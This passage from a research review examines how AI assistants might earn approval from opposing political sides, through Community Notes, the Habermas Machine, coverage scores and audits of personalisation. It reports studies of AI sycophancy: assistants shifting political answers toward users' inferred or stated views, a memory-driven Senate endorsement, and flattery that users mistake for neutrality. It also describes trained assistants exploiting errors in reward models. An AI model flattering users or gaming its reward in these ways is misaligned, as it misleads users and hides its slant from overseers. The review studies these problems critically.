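*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how badly an assistant can serve any person or group. The method measures each person's welfare by how much better or worse off the assistant's choices leave them than a random choice between two answers would. The developer sets a minimum for everybody, then maximises average welfare subject to that minimum. A minimum of zero means that nobody does worse than under random choice, and raising the minimum as far as possible produces the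 max-min rule. The calculation gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum.

The researchers tried this on the Community Alignment dataset, a large collection of people's preferences between assistants' answers. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people and calculated how each would fare under different rules. Some people did worse than under random choice, both when the rule maximised average welfare and when it imitated ordinary training. The minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mainly because protecting a small number of people reduced the average a lot. These results were calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody trained an assistant and showed it to these people. Stray and colleagues also note that the dataset contains no political prompts.

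The guarantee is weak when two sides have exactly opposite preferences. Whatever one side gains compared with random choice, the other loses, so ensuring that neither does worse than random also prevents either from doing better. The method is more useful when the sides also share some preferences, such as a dislike of invented statistics.

Maximizing the minimum could also reward people for exaggerating how much an answer harms them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would, gives nobody a reason to lie. But it can produce much lower average welfare than the best possible method, for example when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

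### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, the system for correcting posts on X, looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain the formula at its core, which predicts how user *u* will rate note *n*:

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is people's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how much more or less generous this user is. The term *f*ᵤ is the user's position on a viewpoint axis, and *f*ₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that axis. The term *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has accounted for viewpoint, and X publishes the note if *i*ₙ is high enough. Users do not have to state their politics, because the algorithm estimates everyone's position from past ratings.

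Suppose all users are equally generous, with 80% at +1 on the axis and 20% at −1. Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful).

| | Rating at +1 | Rating at −1 | Plain average | μ + *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted note | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| Note with wide appeal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

A plain average ranks the slanted note higher because most users are at +1. The formula attributes much of that note's popularity to its viewpoint, so it ranks the other note higher.

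This differs from maximum equal approval in two ways. In this simple version, a note's helpfulness depends on the midpoint between the ratings from the two ends of the axis, so a note rated 1.0 and 0.6 does as well as one rated 0.8 by both, while the second would win under Stray's rule. The formula also gives each user a single position on that axis, whatever the topic. A voter like Adam Johnson, who usually votes Republican but is on the left on immigration, might be placed on the same side for immigration as for other topics.

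*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied the Community Notes method and a simpler one to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The simpler method ranks each statement by the share of people who agree with it in the group that likes it least. This is closer to Stray's rule, but requires the researcher to define the groups in advance. Peacebuilders are presumably more willing than most people in a conflict to agree with the other side.

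### Training on agreement across a divide

Li and colleagues propose using Community Notes ratings to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a note. The developer would calculate a helpfulness score from those predictions and train the model that writes the notes to raise that score.

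They warn that a model trained this way might settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To avoid this, a developer could also reward notes that try something new. If raters cannot tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones, the model might also learn to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are inaccurate. An assistant trained on both sides' approval would face the same risks.

AI-written notes have since done fairly well with human raters. In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.07% of the AI's notes won enough support to count as helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The gap is partly because the AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. The AI still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers. The test also broke down the ratings by the raters' ideology, so it measured how people with different viewpoints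 judged the notes rather than predicting it.

By September 2026, X was using community feedback to guide its own AI writer, partly through model training. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes that X shows widely. Most of their successful notes were on posts where no human had proposed one. X's work is the closest anyone has come to training a model on cross-partisan approval and then letting people on both sides judge the results.

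Writing notes for X is still quite different from answering political questions as an assistant. Notes are short corrections of particular posts. A note about a false statistic can cite evidence, while an answer about whether abortion should be legal depends largely on values. X can also hold back notes that fail, as most did in the field test, but an assistant has to answer before anyone has rated its reply.

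### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried a different way of finding agreement with the Habermas Machine, which they presented in the journal *Science* in October 2024. It helps a small group write a statement on a question of public policy:

1. Each member writes down her opinion.
2. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
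4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a draft.
5. The members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised statement.

In experiments in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The participants held different opinions and judged the statements themselves, so this measured approval directly. But they were members of the public in small groups, and many may have been less committed than the people most likely to complain about an assistant.

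The machine's task is also easier in one respect, because it is given each member's views before it writes, whereas an assistant writing a default answer has to satisfy people whose views it hasn't been given. A group statement usually describes what the members can agree on, so it can leave out the disagreements that a balanced answer would cover. On abortion, a group might endorse better support for pregnant women, which would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know the arguments about legality.

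*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tries to predict how much people would agree with a new statement without asking them. It predicts more agreement when a language model assigns the statement a higher probability, given what the person has already written. The paper checks these predictions against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. This test is useful but small, and searching for the statement with the highest predicted agreement may find statements for which the prediction is wrong.

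### Covering the range of views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) proposed a score for how well an answer represents the range of views and tested it in a study with 1,208 participants. An answer's score is the proportion of perspectives within the range of accepted opinion that it includes. If people hold five such perspectives on immigration and an answer covers two, it scores 0.4.

Coverage and approval are related but different. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a perspective always improves the coverage score, even if it annoys people who hold another view or makes the answer too long. A 150-word answer that covered all five perspectives on immigration would have about 30 words for each, and readers might prefer a fuller account of the two or three most common ones.

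Some researchers have trained models to cover more views. In an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, models representing different communities commented on a question and another model summarised their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a single small model to present several perspectives by itself. That would be cheaper to run and would avoid relying on a separate summary that might favour one community. But a model can name every view and still describe one in a way its supporters dislike, so people from the opposing sides would have to read the answers too.

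Training for coverage also needs examples that contain the missing views. The Community Alignment dataset paper compared the responses of 21 language models with the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. Ali and colleagues report its finding that the responses varied much less than the preferences. If both answers in a comparison take much the same approach, a rater who wants something different cannot express that preference by choosing between them. The paper therefore proposes ways to produce more varied answers for people to compare.

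### Written principles

Developers can also train an assistant on principles that members of the public help to write. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI system. They turned the rules with wide support into a "constitution" and trained a model to follow it. The new model showed less social bias in tests than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and the two had similar political leanings.

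This process measured whether people approved of the principles, not the resulting answers. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still use discretion when principles conflict. For example, a rule to avoid harmful content and a rule to present both sides could require different answers to a question about immigration.

The large companies mostly describe their political aims as properties the text should have. In its guidelines for the Gemini app, Google asks for neutral answers that favour no ideology, party or candidate, unless the user asks otherwise. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view by default and a fair account of the significant views. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to present both sides of a contentious issue.

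Anthropic said in November 2025 that it rewards Claude during training for showing certain character traits that the company has written down. One is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This trait comes closer to describing how readers react, but an assistant could also achieve it by saying very little.

None of these statements commits a company to equal approval from opposing sides. The companies check their progress mainly with the kinds of model-graded tests described earlier. Stray and colleagues object that such tests do not use people's evaluations and measure only liberal or conservative slant, so they miss issues that divide people in other ways.

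*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) shows how a developer can turn such a test into a training method. The method uses 500 prompts to train for equal helpfulness and 500 to train for equal sentiment towards the left and the right. One judging model scores how helpful each response is. Another rates the response's political tilt from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A balanced response earns twice the balance reward of a slightly tilted one and four times that of a strongly tilted one.

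A judge that mistakes neutral text for left-leaning, as models often have, would reward the assistant for leaning right. Human raters from both sides could reveal this error, but only if the developer asked them to rate the trained assistant's answers.

### Training on maximum equal approval

No published study has trained a model on maximum equal approval and tested it with political opponents. Stray and colleagues measured approval on both sides, but they got their balanced answers by prompting GPT-5.4, without further training.

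A developer could make a first attempt with their dataset, which contains almost 30,000 readings of an answer, each with the reader's ratings and position on the issue. The developer would use it to train the model that Stray proposes, which predicts each side's approval, and then reward an assistant for raising the lower of the two predictions. Other collections of human feedback are less suitable. Community Alignment lacks political prompts, and PRISM does not record where its participants stand on the issues.

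The data cover only 20 American issues, so the predictions might fail on other questions. Even on familiar issues, an assistant trained to score well on the predictions tends to exploit their errors, for example by using phrases that the model wrongly predicts opponents of abortion will like. A convincing test would therefore need new readers from both sides and some issues left out of training.

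The trained assistant would also have to earn higher approval than an assistant simply instructed to present both sides, which already averaged 0.68 and 0.69. Training could improve on that instruction, since readers praised balanced answers for clarity and concision less often than they praised default answers. If training only taught the assistant to write more clearly, approval might rise on most issues but barely change among people who object to hearing the other side. Abortion would be a good issue to test, because that is where balance lowered conservatives' approval the most.

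## Does an assistant that adapts to each user count as one assistant?

An assistant could win high approval from both sides by guessing each user's side and arguing for it. In the PARETO data, each side approved slightly more of its own case than of the balanced answer, so this assistant would score higher than the balanced answer with both sides, and the two sides' scores would still be almost equal. But few people would call it neutral once they compared answers. An opponent of abortion might like reading that the law should protect a fetus, then discover that the same assistant had told her neighbour the opposite.

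Each side may accept the answers it receives, which we can call separate acceptance, but it is harder for an assistant to remain acceptable once each side sees the other's answers. A balanced answer avoids this problem because both sides read the same text. An essay that argues for one side at the user's request also avoids it, because she knows what she asked for. The problem arises when an assistant adapts its politics to the user without telling her.

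### What ChatGPT's memory changed

Memory makes this kind of adaptation possible. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

The Algorithms+Elections Project designed its audit before the 2026 midterms to measure how memory affects answers about elections. The 160 participants, from five states with competitive Senate races, installed a browser extension that sent each question through their ChatGPT accounts four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not shown which answers had used memory.

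The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without memory, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If the shift was the same for both parties, memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans less than 0.2 points further apart.

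Some individual answers differed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The judges rated ChatGPT's answer 0 without memory. With memory, ChatGPT recommended the Democrat, and the judges rated that answer −3. They found only two such endorsements, both with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it, so the answer moved towards both the user's party and the middle. If an assistant's default leans left, adapting to users may make Republicans' answers more balanced and Democrats' answers less so.

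These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. AI judges can misread slant, but an error that affected all answers equally would not create a difference between answers with memory on and answers with memory off. The audit may also have missed some adaptation, since turning memory off does not hide everything about the user from the assistant.

An assistant has to guess a user's politics before it can adapt to them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then rate political explanations written with and without their chat history. Including the history made explanations reflect a student's views more only when the model could infer those views accurately. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred views at least roughly correctly for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet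 4 did so for 45%.

### Telling the assistant one's politics

The effects can be much larger when users state their politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. They changed only how the person asking introduced themselves.

| Introduction | Share of questions on which the models answered more like Democrats |
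|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved the models by 28 to 62 percentage points and the progressive one by 10 to 17. On the paper's main measure, which compares the models' answers with each party's survey responses, the conservative shift was eight times larger. This is partly because models that already answer like Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left.

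Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard tests of political bias already imply a certain kind of user. When asked who was probably posing the questions, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of responses. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, they chose the one most popular with Democrats 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. Some of the lean in standard tests may therefore come from models giving the answers they predict an academic would like.

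The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A model's account of what someone wants to hear may not explain why it answered as it did, as the paper acknowledges. Introducing the user as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" also changed the answers very little, so ordinary users would probably still see most of the lean.

The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the most left-leaning models shifted the most to the right, which they see as a sign of accommodation. But a model following an instruction to answer like a Republican would also have to shift more if it started further left.

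*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used a format closer to ordinary conversation. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. The simulated user revealed an opinion over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users, 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing. Its answers shifted almost as far for liberals as for conservatives, unlike those of the models in the multiple-choice test.

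Google's Gemma never took a position on abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Timoneda counts an answer as a refusal if it describes both sides without endorsing either, so many of these models' refusals may have been the kind of balanced answer that did well in the PARETO study.

An assistant's average position can hide such differences. It will average 5 whether it gives everyone a balanced answer or argues for legal abortion to half its users and against it to the other half. But assistants can adapt on some subjects and not others. All six went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism even to a sympathiser. On climate change, four gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost identical answers, but Grok 4.3's answers averaged 9.64 out of 10 for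 agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user and 6.78 for strong sceptics.

### The same question in another language

The language of a question can change the answer too. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages in 16 languages that argued for a position, argued against it or stayed neutral, on each of 14 topics. It then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two kinds. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this "neutral point", and the choice of model for 12%. The direction of the shift depended on the topic, so a single correction for each language would not remove the effect.

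However, the systematic part was only 12% of all the variation. The rest was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language, and it came mainly from the wording of the request. The measure compares neutral passages only with the model's own arguments in that language, so it would miss a change that shifted all three kinds of passage together.

The paper also tested whether the models argued equally well for and against each position. An AI judge found 14.5% of the pairs of arguments uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Models whose neutral point depended more on language also tended to be less even-handed, though 11 models are too few to establish a firm link.

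An assistant's answers can vary with the language of the request, which matters most when the opposing sides speak different languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested two American and two Chinese models on 60 issues concerning the two countries. On Chinese issues, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's English texts were entirely favourable, compared with 30.2% of its Chinese texts. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the share rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. In Chinese, the models were also more critical of the United States on subjects such as its policy on Taiwan. Overall, the language of the request mattered slightly more than the developer's country. These models are now old, but they illustrate the problem. An American and a Chinese reader could each find the answer in their own language fair, while someone who read both would see that they conflict.

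### Arguments for and against adapting

One reason to adapt is to respect the user's values. A woman who opposes abortion and wants advice about an unplanned pregnancy may not want a debate about whether abortion should be legal. The February 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) let a user's history override many default instructions without an explicit request, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". Adaptation can also make answers more relevant. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that people working on software tasks generally liked personalisation when it saved effort or brought in useful information, though the study had only 20 participants.

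*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model that answers each party differently could reduce the pressure for separate partisan assistants, but warns that it could also divide people in a less visible way. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19% to 24% of new questions, while a small Qwen model did so on only 3% to 4%.

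The main argument against adapting is that it can become flattery, which users are bad at noticing. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The flattering chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 7% of users of a flattering AI spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% who said this of a less flattering one. High approval from both sides is therefore poor evidence of neutrality if the assistant adapts to its users.

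Critics also fear that an assistant that adapts to each user will give people different facts. If supporters and opponents of legal abortion read different facts about medical risk, they will find it harder to argue productively, and neither will know why the other seems so badly informed. Critics also fear that adaptation makes political arguments much more persuasive, but there is less evidence for this. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Hackenburg and colleagues in which tailoring arguments to a person's background or initial opinion had only a small effect on persuasion, compared with changes such as using a larger model.

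### Adapting the style or the substance

An assistant can provide most of the benefits of adaptation without choosing facts and arguments based on the user's politics. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, the one-sided presentation of facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant could be friendly to everyone and still give both sides the same evidence. It may not need to flatter, either. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" version of an AI 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47, but the ordinary version did not differ significantly from the flattering ones.

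Length, reading level and warmth are fairly clearly matters of style. Vocabulary is harder to classify. An assistant could write "unborn child" to opponents of abortion and "fetus" to supporters, but each side might see the other's version as taking a position. Changing the wording for each side would probably also gain little, judging by Feroz and Kunst's experiment with reworded headlines.

Some of the facts an assistant gives should depend on the user's circumstances. A Texan who asks about abortion law needs a different answer from someone in Michigan. A developer can allow for this by requiring that the facts and arguments stay the same when only the user's politics change. Two Texans who disagree about abortion would then get the same account of Texas law and the same arguments about whether it is just.

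This rule is difficult to enforce because a user's circumstances can hint at their politics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit that gives an AI agent a one-line memory about its user. Some memories state the user's party, and others state an occupation, such as college professor (a mostly Democratic group in the United States) or real estate broker (a more Republican one). Another says the user keeps a houseplant, to show how much an irrelevant memory changes the answers. If an assistant gave professors and brokers different arguments about abortion, it would probably be responding to their likely politics, because neither job is relevant to the question.

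Before the midterms, ChatGPT seems to have adapted to users partly by changing the substance of its answers. The Princeton researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attributed the slant to what the answers emphasised. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

### Showing each side the other's answers

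Researchers could test directly whether acceptance survives comparison:

1. People from both sides ask the same political questions in their own accounts, rate the answers and say whether they accept the assistant as neutral.
2. The researchers pair each person with someone from the other side in similar circumstances, and show each of them the other's answers with personal details removed.
3. They explain that the same assistant wrote both sets of answers, and ask again about approval and acceptance.

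A comparison group should do the same with memory off. Assistants vary their answers anyway, and some people may lose confidence when they see any difference at all. Suppose the results were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Accept the assistant before comparing | Accept it after comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 70% | 66% |
| Memory on | 74% | 52% |

Memory raises acceptance by 4 percentage points before people compare answers but lowers it by 14 points afterward. A developer who looked only at acceptance before the comparison would conclude that memory had made the assistant more acceptable.

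How users react to comparing their answers would depend partly on what they think an assistant is for. Some might not mind that it argues for each user's side, just as they don't mind a library lending books to both. Others would feel deceived, especially if they had taken a one-sided answer for a neutral one. If both sides still accept the assistant after comparing answers, it makes sense to count it as one assistant, even if no two users ever read the same words. If they accept it only until they compare, it is more like two partisan assistants with the same name.

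Going by the Princeton figures, most pairs of answers from ChatGPT would look similar, and average acceptance might barely fall. But a campaigner could publish the Michigan endorsement beside a neutral answer a Republican received to the same question. Researchers should therefore also report how often a pair of answers makes someone withdraw their acceptance, and show the worst pairs they find.
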